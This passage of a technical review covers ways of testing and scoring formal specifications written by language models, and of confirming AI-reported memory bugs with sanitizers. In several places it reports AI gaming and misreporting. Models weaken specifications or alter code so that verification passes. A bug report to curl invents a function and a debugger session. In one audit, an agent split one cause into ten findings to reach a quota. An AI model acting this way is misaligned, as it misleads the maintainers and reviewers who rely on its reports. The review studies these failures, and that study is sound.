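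They also found four bugs in the allocator itself, two while testing partial specifications and two while refining and proving the specification of the main allocation function. In one of the latter, when a caller requested almost the largest possible amount of memory, the size wrapped around to 0 and the function returned a valid pointer to an empty block. A few ordinary tests would be unlikely to include a request of that size.

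### Inputs that don't depend on the model's precondition

Bennet builds its inputs from the precondition, so it cannot show that the precondition is too narrow. If a model's precondition requires `n` to be 3, Bennet will test `sum` only on arrays of length 3, and every test will pass. Existing tests can supply inputs that don't come from the model's precondition.

In *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis*, Suresh, Korczynski and Vanegue (2026) run generated specifications against two large C++ projects. A coding agent replaces the fixed inputs in each function's unit tests with inputs from a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs and favours those that reach new parts of the code. Their system, Spec-Agent, compiles the model's precondition and postcondition into assertions. If an input violates an assertion, the model receives that input and tries again.

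With the best model tested, the final specification passed for 85.9% of 651 functions in the first project, BDE, and 77.7% of 508 in the second, BlazingMQ. All the remaining specifications failed to compile. Two experts also reviewed a random sample of 100 specifications from each project and found no incorrect ones. Testing is slow, taking an average of 400 seconds per function, compared with 170 seconds for the model to write and revise the specification.

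Suresh and colleagues ran the fuzzer only on specifications that had already passed the project's own unit tests. It found counterexamples for 0.4% of these specifications in BDE and 8.0% in BlazingMQ, a difference they attribute to weaker unit tests in BlazingMQ. These rates do not apply directly to CNnotator, because its 100 generated inputs are more varied than a few fixed tests. But they are a reason not to expect the clean result of the manual inspection to hold for larger programs.

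A model can also write a specification from tests without seeing the program. Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, with the aim of helping companies that do not want to send their source code to an outside model. Their model receives a Java method's signature, its tests and the recorded values of selected variables before and after each call. It writes the specification in JML, a language for specifying Java programs.

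In one example, a method deposits money into an account and updates a checksum, but the tests check only the balance. The record shows that, each time starting from 7, the checksum rises to 100 after a deposit of 3, to 162 after a deposit of 5 and to 224 after a deposit of 7. From this the model infers that the checksum increases by 31 times the amount deposited. If a programmer later deletes the line that updates the checksum, the tests will still pass, but the specification will reveal the change.

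The specification then has to pass two checks on the company's own computers. In the first, a bounded model checker translates the program and specification into logical formulas and searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. This covers many inputs at once, but the checker unrolls each loop only five times, so in a Java version of `sum` it would miss an error that first appeared at the tenth element. The second checks whether the specification allows every recorded call. It catches mistakes that Bennet cannot detect, such as a precondition that requires deposits above 10 when one of the tests deposited 5.

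Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write specifications for 22 small methods. The specifications for 11 methods passed both checks, seven of them on the first attempt. For nine others, the model used valid JML that the checker did not support, so these cases give little evidence about whether the specifications were right. In the last two cases, the checker reported a failure but gave no concrete input, so the model had to guess what to change. These two cases support Byrnes and Dodds's preference for checks that produce counterexamples.

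"Tests alone" in the title applies only to the first attempt, because later attempts also use counterexamples that the checker derives from the code. Both checks treat the existing program as correct, so a bug in it could become part of the specification.

### Contracts that a solver explores

Ayon and Ahmed (2026), in *SpecPylot*, generate specifications for Python. Their tool has a model write them as conditions above the function, using a library called icontract. For a Python version of `sum`, they might look like this:

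```python
@require(lambda a: all(isinstance(x, int) for x in a))
@ensure(lambda a, result: result == sum(a))
def total(a):
    s = 0
    for x in a:
        s += x
    return s
```

The first line is the precondition that every element is an integer. The second is the postcondition that the result equals the output of Python's built-in `sum`. Python's integers can grow as large as necessary, so the specification doesn't need a clause about overflow.

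SpecPylot checks these conditions with CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool. CrossHair runs the function with symbols in place of specific values and records what must be true of those symbols for the program to follow each path. A solver then looks for values that meet a path's requirements but violate one of the conditions being checked. In `total`, each list length gives a different path, and lists can be any length, so the search needs a limit.

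There are three possible results. A specification passes if CrossHair explores all the paths within the configured limits and finds no counterexample. A counterexample refutes the specification, and the model may then revise the conditions but not the program. If the search ends early without a counterexample, the result is inconclusive. It should not count as a pass, because that would inflate the pass rate most for the programs CrossHair had explored least.

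Ayon and Ahmed tested 20 small programs, of which 16 passed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15 passed with GPT-4o. The rest were inconclusive. Most of the programs passed without revision. The inconclusive ones, such as binary search and a square root function, had loops or many branches. Ayon and Ahmed stress that a pass is not a proof, because the limits may exclude an input that fails. The pass rates also don't measure how much the specifications require, since a postcondition that the result is an integer would pass for `total` too.

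### Assertions inside the program

A postcondition can show that the final answer is wrong, but not where the calculation went wrong. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, train models to place assertions at points inside a program. In a Python version of `sum` that uses an index, the start of each pass through the loop could have this one:

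```python
assert s == sum(a[:i])
```

An assertion in the program `sum` states that `s` holds the total of the elements before position `i`. SpecCoder tests such an assertion by running it in a correct program and in mutants, which are copies of the program with a small deliberate error. One mutant of `sum` might start at `i = 1`. It returns the right total when the first element is 0, but for {4, 5, 6} the assertion fails immediately, since `s` is 0 and should be 4. The assertion `i >= 0` is also true of the correct program, but it holds in the mutant too, so it does not expose the error.

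SpecCoder scores each assertion in two ways:

correctness = (tests on which it holds every time) / (tests that reach it)

completeness = (mutants it rejects) / (mutants it could reject)

Correctness is scored on runs of the correct program. Completeness counts only mutants whose changed line comes before the assertion and whose runs reach it. Both scores are necessary, because an assertion that always fails would reject every mutant. To create training examples, a teacher model adds assertions to programs that have passed more than 30 tests and revises them after each run. SpecCoder accepts the result only if every assertion has a correctness of 1 and every assertion with mutants to reject has a completeness of at least 0.9.

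Le-Anh and colleagues trained three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder on these examples. They then tested the models on HumanExec, their collection of 150 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, with new mutants that had played no part in the training. The average scores were:

| Model size | Correctness before training | Correctness after | Completeness before training | Completeness after |
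|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 14B | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 32B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

Before training, most of the assertions were valid code, but only 39% of them rejected at least one mutant. After training, 83% did. Completeness measures only the share of tried errors that the assertions catch, so they might miss other bugs. Correctness improved less, reaching only 0.81 for the largest model, so some of its assertions still fail in correct programs. When an assertion fails in new code, the assertion itself may be wrong, so a programmer has to check it before changing the code.

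## Specifications that pass but say the wrong thing

A specification can pass every test because it is right, or because it demands too little of the program or too much of its callers. Le-Anh and colleagues used two scores to tell a useful assertion from an empty one. A whole specification needs four, since its precondition and its postcondition can each go wrong in two ways:

| | Correct if it | Complete if it |
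|---|---|---|
| Precondition | admits every input the function should handle | excludes every input on which the function fails |
| Postcondition | accepts every right output | rejects every wrong output |

*Spec-Harness* uses the words in this sense. Other papers, including *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) and, for Rust programs, *VerusEval* (2026), call a specification "complete" if it accepts every right output and "sound" if it rejects the wrong ones.

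### Three bad specifications of `sum`

Suppose a model writes `i <= n` instead of `i < n` in the memory specification of `sum`:

```c
/*@ requires take A = each (i32 i; 0i32 <= i && i <= n)
                      { RW<int>(array_shift<int>(a, i)) }; @*/
```

The caller must now supply `n + 1` elements. Bennet allocates them, so the faulty loop reads `a[n]` from memory it owns and passes all hundred tests, as does the correct loop. The precondition is wrong because it excludes an ordinary call with the array {4, 5, 6} and `n = 3`.

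Byrnes and Dodds describe such over-permissive annotations as a way for the model to "cheat", but they consider them acceptable. They argue that such an annotation is still a valid specification, and that the right amount of memory often depends on how the rest of the program calls the function. For this reason they gave the model the whole program, and on inspection they found no annotation that conflicted with the calls in the same file. Their argument is reasonable if the code already works and the aim is to describe how it uses memory. The function is safe for any caller that meets the precondition, and a caller that supplies only `n` elements will fail its own test. But passing the test doesn't show whether the loop is right, and a library's callers may be in programs that nobody tests.

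If a precondition is never true, such as `n < 0 && n > 0`, a verifier will accept any postcondition for any code, including a version of `sum` that always returns 7. The verifier checks a claim of the form "if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*))", where *P* is the precondition and *Q* is the postcondition. When *P* is false for every *x*, the claim holds for every *x*, and logicians call it vacuously true.

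The third bad specification has the postcondition "returns an integer". It is correct, since it accepts 15 for {4, 5, 6}, but it also accepts 16 and 22. The C return type already guarantees that the result is an integer.

A solver can detect the most extreme cases. Lee and Heo's tool, Expecto, translates plain-language descriptions into formal specifications. It then checks that at least one combination of input and output satisfies the specification and that at least one violates it. Every output of the right type satisfies "returns an integer", so Expecto would reject that postcondition as trivial.

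Many useless specifications survive this check. In one test problem, the program must decide whether two squares intersect, and an older method produced the postcondition that the answer is "YES" or "NO". The answer "MAYBE" violates this postcondition, so it isn't logically trivial, but it accepts the wrong answer for every pair of squares. Known examples help more than the solver's checks. Lee and Heo tried Expecto on 127 competitive programming problems and counted the specifications that accepted all the known correct outputs and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. With only syntax and type checks, there were 35. The solver's two checks raised the number to 40, and three example inputs with their correct outputs raised it to 59.

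### How Spec-Harness scores a specification

Spec-Harness assesses specifications of Java methods against known examples, and it needs an implementation known to be correct to produce them. A test generator proposes inputs, along with boundary values and inputs that expose mutants, and Spec-Harness runs the implementation on each. If the method returns normally, the input and output form a valid pair. If it throws an exception or times out, the input becomes a candidate for the invalid inputs that a precondition should exclude. For scoring, Spec-Harness uses the five valid pairs that together reach the most branches and expose the most mutants.

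It then generates up to five wrong outputs from each correct one. For an integer *o*, these include *o* ± 1, *o* ± 2 and 0.

The checks themselves do not run the method. Spec-Harness replaces its body with a stub that fixes the input *x* and the output *y*, and asks a verifier to prove

if *P*(*x*), then *Q*(*x*, *y*).

In parallel, Spec-Harness has the verifier try to prove the negation of each check. A failed proof might only mean that the verifier couldn't find one, so Spec-Harness counts a check as accepted or rejected only if one of the two proofs succeeds within 300 seconds, and otherwise leaves it out of the score. Postcondition correctness is the share of decided checks in which the specification accepts a correct output, and postcondition completeness is the share in which it rejects a wrong one.

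For a Java version of `sum` with the valid pair {4, 5, 6} and 15, four postconditions would do as follows:

| Postcondition | Accepts 15 | Rejects, out of 13, 14, 16, 17 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The result is the total | yes | all five |
| The result is odd if an odd number of elements are odd, and even otherwise | yes | 14, 16 and 0 |
| The result is an integer | yes | none |
| The result is the total plus one | no | 13, 14, 17 and 0 |

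The second specification is true of every correct run but catches only some errors. The last is useless even though it rejects four of the five wrong outputs.

Separate checks test the precondition on the same inputs. A precondition that demands an extra element rejects the valid call with `n = 3`. A missing precondition admits `n = 4`, on which the Java version throws an exception. A precondition that is never true excludes every input and lets every output pass, because the "if" part of the specification is false. It therefore succeeds at excluding invalid inputs and accepting right outputs, but scores 0 on accepting valid inputs and rejecting wrong outputs.

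Separate scores matter because they help show which parts of a specification to loosen and which to tighten. *Spec-Harness* gives the example of a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote the precondition that the character lies between "A" and "z", which excludes valid inputs such as "+". Its postcondition required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it would accept "Q" for "b". The verifier accepted this specification, but correcting it requires loosening the precondition and tightening the postcondition.

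### What verifiers had accepted

The main experiment scored 14,934 specifications that a verifier had already accepted. Two older tools that use no language model wrote some of them, and six language models with eleven prompts wrote the rest. Only 35.6% scored at least 0.75 for both the correctness and the completeness of their postconditions. The share that reached 0.75 was 65.2% for correctness and 40.1% for completeness.

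Most of these failures are omissions. Of the accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those were the original program with nothing added. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program, usually the method body. Spec-Harness gives both groups a score of zero, which explains most of the shortfall in correctness. About 9% had low correctness for other reasons, including checks that the verifier could not decide. Outright wrong postconditions should be rare here, since the verifier had proved each one for the code it was given. A further 18.9% of the specifications accepted every correct output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones.

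The verifier accepted specifications from Houdini, one of the two older tools, for 94% of the methods in one benchmark and 67% in the other, more than for any model. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. But a verifier assumes preconditions are true and never refutes them, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. Almost none of its specifications scored well on both postcondition measures.

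Several of the models are old, but the gap remains with newer ones. The coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol without access to the scores, wrote specifications that the verifier accepted for 88% of 120 methods, and 60% reached 0.75 on both measures. On a second set of 120, the figures were 74% and 25%.

The scores are approximate. Two doctoral students with long experience of Java judged 100 of the specifications, and the 0.75 threshold gave the same verdict as theirs on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that excluded valid inputs, an error that the two postcondition measures do not always penalise. The verifier's arithmetic also ignores overflow, so Spec-Harness would not reliably assess the clause about running totals in the specification of `sum`.

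### Mutants as a measure of strength

Spec-Harness changes the output directly. The alternative is to use mutants of the program, as SpecCoder does for assertions. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of scoring for postconditions that a model writes from a description in ordinary language, a task called nl2postcond. A postcondition counts as correct if it holds on every test of a reference program, and its strength is the share of mutants that violate it on at least one test.

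The postcondition about odd and even totals can catch the mutant of `sum` that starts at `a[1]`. On {4, 5, 6}, the mutant returns 11, which is odd like the true total, so the postcondition accepts it. On {5, 4, 6}, the mutant returns 10, which is even although one element is odd, so the postcondition rejects it. One such test is enough to catch the mutant. The postcondition "returns an integer" would not reject any mutant on any test.

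With GPT-4, Endres and colleagues got a correct postcondition for up to 96% of the problems in a Python benchmark, and the correct ones rejected up to 81% of the mutants on average. They also tried the method on old bugs in large Java projects, and the postconditions caught 64 of them. This gives the score some practical meaning, because those bugs were real programming mistakes rather than planted ones.

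The standard objection to scoring specifications by the mutants they reject is that some mutants behave exactly like the original. In `sum`, changing `i < n` to `i != n` makes no difference because the precondition requires `n` to be at least 0. No correct specification can reject this mutant, so counting it makes a perfect specification look weak. For a method that swaps the case of letters, *Spec-Harness* reports that an exact specification rejected 31 of 33 mutants (94%), and the other two were equivalent to the original.

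Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) show in *MutDafny* how much work such mutants can cause. Their tool made 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs and ran the verifier on each one against the original specification. On average, the verifier rejected 82% of a program's mutants. Of the 30,459 mutants that survived, 11,035 were in methods with a postcondition, which was too many to read. They picked 24 files and examined the 284 surviving mutants in them, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 50 were unclear, and the remaining 77 led them to five weak specifications.

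One of the five specifications is for a method that should return the elements two arrays have in common. Its postcondition requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but does not require every shared element to be in the result. If someone deletes the lines that add elements, the method always returns an empty list and still passes verification. Language models wrote four of the five programs for an earlier study, whose authors noticed only one of the weaknesses when they inspected the programs by hand.

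Endres and colleagues avoid this objection by asking a model for many solutions to the same problem and keeping as mutants only those whose output differs from the reference program's on at least one test. This excludes the `i != n` version, provided the tests use only permitted inputs. It also excludes any mutant that differs only on an untested input, though that mutant may be the most informative one. Endres and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes resemble real bugs more than a swapped operator does.

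In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use the compiler to find equivalent mutants. They start with 188 kinds of change to C code, discard 35 that never affect behaviour, and use the rest to make mutants, which they compile with optimisation on. If a mutant's machine code is identical to the original's, they discard the mutant. This is quick and needs no tests, but it finds only some equivalent mutants. The `i != n` version of `sum` would normally be kept, because the compiler isn't given the precondition and has to allow for a negative `n`.

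SpecSyn shows the model surviving mutants and prompts it for a stronger specification, until the specification rejects at least 75% of them or five rounds have passed. Ma and colleagues also checked whether this strengthens specifications by a measure other than the mutant score, by comparing the results with human-written specifications for 50 C programs. With GPT-5, the generated specifications covered 75.9% of the human-written conditions, compared with 63.3% without refinement.

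A high mutant score also depends on what counts as a rejection. The benchmark FormalBench counts a mutant as rejected whenever verification fails. *Spec-Harness* examined this score for 55 specifications and found that only 27% of the rejections came from a postcondition that excluded the mutant's behaviour. The rest were timeouts or unrelated failures in the altered code. Even an empty specification of the case-swapping method scored 9%.

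### When the model changes what it was asked to prove

In the experiments so far, the model chose the specification. A model that is given a specification may also alter it. For example, a model that has to prove that `sum` returns the total could change the postcondition to "returns an integer" and prove that instead.

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, measured how often this happens. VeriFast is a verifier for C that uses separation logic, and a proof in it needs many extra annotations, such as loop invariants. They gave 303 functions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o and asked for whatever annotations the proof required. Each function came in three versions, one with its behaviour described in English and two with a formal precondition and postcondition. At least two people compared each of the 2,727 outputs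 with its input:

| Precondition and postcondition in the output | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the input | 2,375 | 87% |
| Stronger | 146 | 5% |
| Weaker | 116 | 4% |
| Changed in another way | 90 | 3% |

All but two of the 116 weaker specifications came from the English descriptions. When the models received a formal specification, they almost never weakened it. Whether a specification is weaker than an English description is partly a matter of interpretation, and the people comparing them often disagreed at first. Most of the changes in the last row were duplicated or missing specifications.

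The models altered the code more often, and in 246 outputs (9.0%) the function no longer behaved as before. More than half of these did not compile, which a harness would detect immediately. But 102 had small changes in meaning, such as an added or deleted `if` statement, and a verifier would check the altered function without flagging the change. Only 31.4% of all outputs passed verification.

A harness can prevent such changes by inserting the model's annotations into the original file, as CNnotator does. Fan and colleagues object that a strict ban goes too far, because some programs cannot be verified until somebody corrects the code or strengthens the specification. A harness could allow these edits but report them separately, so that nobody mistakes a proof about the new program for a proof about the old one.

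### Theorem statements

A proof in Lean covers every case, which no set of runs can do for `sum`. It has the same weakness as a passing specification, however, because the proof checker has no access to what the author of the statement meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem, which in its usual short form states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A closed interval such as the numbers from 0 to 1 is compact.) Lean accepts all three of these statements as well-formed:

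1. For every non-empty compact set *K* and continuous function *f*, there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for all *y* in *K*.
2. The same, without the word "non-empty".
3. For every non-empty compact set *K* and continuous function *f*, and for every *y* in *K*, there is an *x* in *K* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*).

The first is the intended theorem. The second is false because an empty set contains no *x*, so any attempt to prove it will fail. The third is trivially true because one can always choose *x* = *y*. A model could prove it in one line, and Lean would accept the proof. It corresponds to the postcondition "returns an integer". An equally trivial theorem about `mySum` would be that, for every array, `mySum` returns some number.

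Researchers call a formal statement faithful if it means the same as the original text, whether or not that text is true. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests models on 227 statements from mathematics textbooks and keeps the books' imprecisions. It flags 18 of the statements because they are false as written or have lost necessary context. A faithful translation of a false statement is also false, so a failed proof attempt doesn't show that the translation is unfaithful.

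The source text may also have more than one reasonable meaning. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) therefore has a third label, besides faithful and unfaithful, for cases where the verdict depends on a choice the text leaves open. *AIProver* (2026) has the model match each clause of the English theorem to the part of the Lean statement that expresses it, then check the Lean statement for conditions that the English does not contain. The second step would catch an extra assumption, the counterpart of a precondition that is too narrow, but the method again relies on the model's own judgment.

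### Comparing a specification with a reference

Programs offer more to test than textbook theorems do. *VERINA* has 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a reference specification and a set of tests. In one task, the program removes the element at a given position from an array, counting positions from 0. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and position 2, a good specification accepts the output [1, 2, 4, 5] and rejects [1, 2, 4], which is too short, and [1, 2, 4, 4], whose last element is wrong. It must also reject position 5 as an input, because the array has no such position. The median task has five tests that a specification should accept and twelve that it should reject.

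VERINA first tries to prove how a generated specification relates to the reference, and uses tests if the proof fails. In 2025 the best model tested, o3, wrote a fully satisfactory specification for 52.3% of the tasks. That figure was probably too high. *VeriScale* (2026) added harder tests, which lowered scores by about 24% for specifications and 11% for code, relative to the original tests. Many specifications had evidently passed because the original tests didn't include the wrong outputs they would accept.

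*CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark of 161 Lean tasks, requires the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference specification, and then to prove that its program satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, models completed both parts for only one task.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, repeated the evaluation with agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result rose to 59 tasks out of 161. Much of the remaining gap came from the benchmark itself, where they found errors in 80 of the reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. On the references without known defects, Claude and GPT-5.4 wrote programs and proved them correct in about 90% of cases.

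A common error was to write "*P* and *Q*" instead of "if *P*, then *Q*". For example, the specification for `sum` should require that for every `i`, if `i` is between 0 and `n - 1`, then `a[i]` stays unchanged. With "and", it also requires every `i` to be between 0 and `n - 1`, which no program can satisfy because it is false for `i = n`.

Trying to prove a program correct exposes errors that make a specification impossible to satisfy, but often misses errors that make it too weak. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed references, and Lean accepted the proofs. Testing alone had also missed most of the flaws. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) ran generated inputs against the references in both benchmarks, checking among other things whether a specification allows two different outputs for one input. It found 18 faulty specifications in CLEVER.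 In VERINA it found 13 in nine minutes, and a prover found three more. These tests are far from exhaustive, but they are quick enough to run on every new specification.

Comparison with a reference can fail when both specifications are reasonable. In 13 CLEVER tasks, the description had more than one defensible reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference's reading. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write up to four readings for each unsolved task, but only 15 of its 290 attempts matched the reference. If any acceptable reading of the description counts as a success, Claude's specifications succeeded on 159 of the 161 tasks over its three runs. That number is less certain than the count of faulty references because it relies on the agent's own assessment, though the researchers inspected it.

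*Beyond Type-checking* (2026) evaluated specifications on both benchmarks in September 2026. It records a zero when it finds no proof that a specification is equivalent to the reference, but warns that a zero does not prove that the two differ. It also shows a specification of the integer square root that is equivalent to the reference although their texts are only moderately similar, which is a problem for scores such as BLEU that measure textual similarity.

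### A valid proof of an empty equivalence

A proof that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for task 67 of CLEVER shows what acceptance by Lean does settle. The task was to prove that Claude's specification *P* and the reference *Q* are equivalent. CLEVER expresses this as a theorem about every possible program *f*:

(for every input *x*, *f* satisfies *P* on *x*) if and only if (for every input *x*, *f* satisfies *Q* on *x*).

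Both specifications contained a mistake that made them impossible to satisfy on some input. No program satisfies *P* on every input, so the left side is false for every *f*, and the right side is false for the same reason. Two false statements are equivalent, so the theorem is true, and Lean accepted Claude's proof of it.

The proof is valid and covers infinitely many programs, but the same theorem can hold for two specifications that require different results. Suppose *P* requires the total of an array, *Q* requires its largest element, and both require the result for an empty array to be 0 and 1 at once. No program can satisfy either specification, so they are equivalent under CLEVER's theorem, even though for {4, 5, 6} *P* accepts only 15 and *Q* accepts only 6.

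Sosso and colleagues suggest two remedies. The theorem could compare the specifications separately on each input, which would expose the difference between 15 and 6. Or the benchmark could require, for each specification, a program that provably satisfies it. No such program exists for either specification in task 67, so this requirement would have revealed the mistake before anyone compared them.

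## Claims that a program contains a memory error

A claim that a C program reads or writes memory it shouldn't is the easiest kind to settle with a sanitizer. No one has to write a specification, because the C standard already forbids the operation, and a single run that ends in a sanitizer report, like the one for the faulty `sum`, is enough to confirm the claim. The report gives the type of error, the line where it happened and the calls that led to it. Anyone who has the code and the input can repeat the run.

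### Firefox and FFmpeg

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searches for memory errors. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and prompt a model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible vulnerability and runs the program to check whether it is real. It then either reports that it found nothing or returns a bug report with a proof-of-concept input.

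They concentrate on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. They write that tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Their main evidence is a set of 112 bugs that they found in the Firefox browser with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all of which turned out to be real.

They also had no false positives in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, after several hundred runs costing about $10,000. One of the bugs there was 16 years old. The decoder numbers the slices in a video frame and uses the number 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. In a frame with 65,536 slices, a real slice also has that number, and the decoder writes outside its memory. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, and years of testing with random files had missed the bug.

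Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that early attempts to have GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 find bugs in Firefox by reading its code produced too many false positives to be practical. In the newer system, the model has to build and run a test case for each suspected bug, which eliminates those that can't be reproduced. With Mythos Preview, this system found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The models also improved a great deal in the meantime, so running the code doesn't explain all of the improvement.

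### What curl's developers received

The developers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, received much worse reports. They began paying for reports of vulnerabilities in 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, explains why in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se. More than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did from 2025 on. Stenberg blames the many AI-generated reports, but also people who exaggerated their findings in the hope of a reward, so the decline doesn't reflect only the accuracy of the models.

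*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts one of Stenberg's examples, a May 2025 report about curl's HTTP/3 code. The report included a proof of concept, setup instructions and debugger output, but the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. A model can invent a sanitizer report just as easily, so a sanitizer report is evidence only if the recipient can run the program on the same input and get the same result.

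In daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg writes that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that their quality was higher than ever. Earlier that month, someone with access to Mythos Preview had used it to scan curl's code. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives about limits that curl's documentation mentions, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability.

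This is consistent with what Carlini and colleagues wrote about AddressSanitizer. The scan found no memory errors in curl, and the model had "confirmed" its findings by rereading the source code. The report also described about twenty bugs not classed as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among them.

A later batch did come with inputs to run. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities and programs to reproduce them. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team classified them as follows:

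| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong: the proposed fix would have created the flaw | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to real problems, though only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the team had recently raised. A reproducer shows what curl does, but whether that is wrong depends on what curl is supposed to do. This question mostly doesn't arise for memory errors, but most vulnerabilities in curl are of other kinds. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the team had confirmed in 2026 by then. AddressSanitizer would probably not have detected most of the others.

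### The library or its caller

Even for a memory error, a genuine sanitizer report may not show which code needs fixing. If a program calls the correct version of `sum` with {4, 5, 6} and `n = 4`, AddressSanitizer reports the same invalid read, on the same line, as it does for the faulty loop with `n = 3`. In this case the mistake is in the caller, which violated the precondition, rather than in `sum`. If nobody has written down a precondition, the developers have to decide whether the caller or `sum` is at fault.

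Rust offers a way to settle this in advance. Many Rust programs use C libraries through a binding, a layer of Rust code that makes the C functions available. Calling C requires code marked `unsafe`, but a binding can wrap the call in a function that ordinary, safe code may use:

```rust
pub fn sum_slice(a: &[i32], n: i32) -> i32 {
    unsafe { sum(a.as_ptr(), n) }
}
```

The compiler accepts the call `sum_slice(&[4, 5, 6], 4)`, which makes `sum` read out of bounds. In Rust, this is a bug in the binding. A binding is sound only if no program written entirely in safe Rust can cause undefined behaviour through it, so callers may pass anything the compiler accepts. This binding could use the length stored in the slice `a` instead of `n`.

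*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) turns this principle into a rule for bug reports. If the reported bug is in a safe function, the program that reproduces the error must not contain any unsafe code, which the compiler enforces when the program begins with `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`. If the reported bug is in an unsafe function, the program must meet every condition in that function's documentation. In one of the paper's examples, a function in a binding for the SSH library libssh2 returns a string whose memory the C library frees the next time the program calls that function. A program that calls the function twice and then prints the first string reads freed memory, although all of the program's own code is safe.

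Momeu and Sen used AI agents to find 225 cases of undefined behaviour in 16 widely used Rust packages. Safe code alone could trigger all but 23 of them. They also found other kinds of defects. They have sent 83 of their combined findings to the packages' maintainers, who have fixed 26 and rejected none.

### When there is no sanitizer report

A sanitizer would also have to report every real bug to separate real bugs from hallucinations perfectly. AddressSanitizer misses some errors even when given an input that triggers them, as in the redzone and quarantine examples, and the model often never finds such an input. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash looked for vulnerabilities. Checking a suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming one, and the agents abandoned 63% of the checks they started, so they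 may have dropped some correct suspicions.

Momeu and Sen also ran a controlled experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash examined one binding 24 times and filed 838 findings. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, graded the findings and rejected only one as false. Of the 838, 505 concerned defects that a sanitizer or Miri confirmed in at least one of the 24 audits. The grader accepted all 231 of these that had no run of their own and relied on reading the code or on an existing public report. No person graded the findings, and the agents could read earlier reports of some of the bugs, so the accuracy may be lower. But the result suggests that recent models are often right about memory errors without running anything.

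A sanitizer report gives a maintainer evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the model. For example, one of the bugs is a data race in the binding for the version-control library libgit2. The program that reproduces it normally finishes without any visible error, but ThreadSanitizer produced a report in all ten runs.

Agents seldom collected such evidence unless instructed to. The share of findings that met Momeu and Sen's standard was at most 51% in any group of audits without rules about evidence, and at least 74% in every group with them. A strict standard can also leave real defects unreported. Across the experiment, the graders disagreed with 104 of 716 decisions not to file a suspected defect, mostly because the defect was real but the agent could not reproduce it.

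### Matching a crash to a bug

One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so developers often group crashes by signature, which usually combines the type of error with the place where it occurred. Every input that sends the faulty loop in `sum` past the end of an array causes an invalid read on the same line, so developers need to examine only one of these crashes.

Signatures can group crashes that have different causes or separate crashes that share one. The correct `sum` with a bad caller has the same signature as the faulty `sum`, unless the signature also includes the calling function. A caller that miscalculates a length may cause a crash in `sum` on one run and in another function on the next. Momeu and Sen therefore require one report per root cause, which they define as whatever a single coherent fix removes. In one of their audits, an agent that had to reach a target number of findings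 split one cause into ten.

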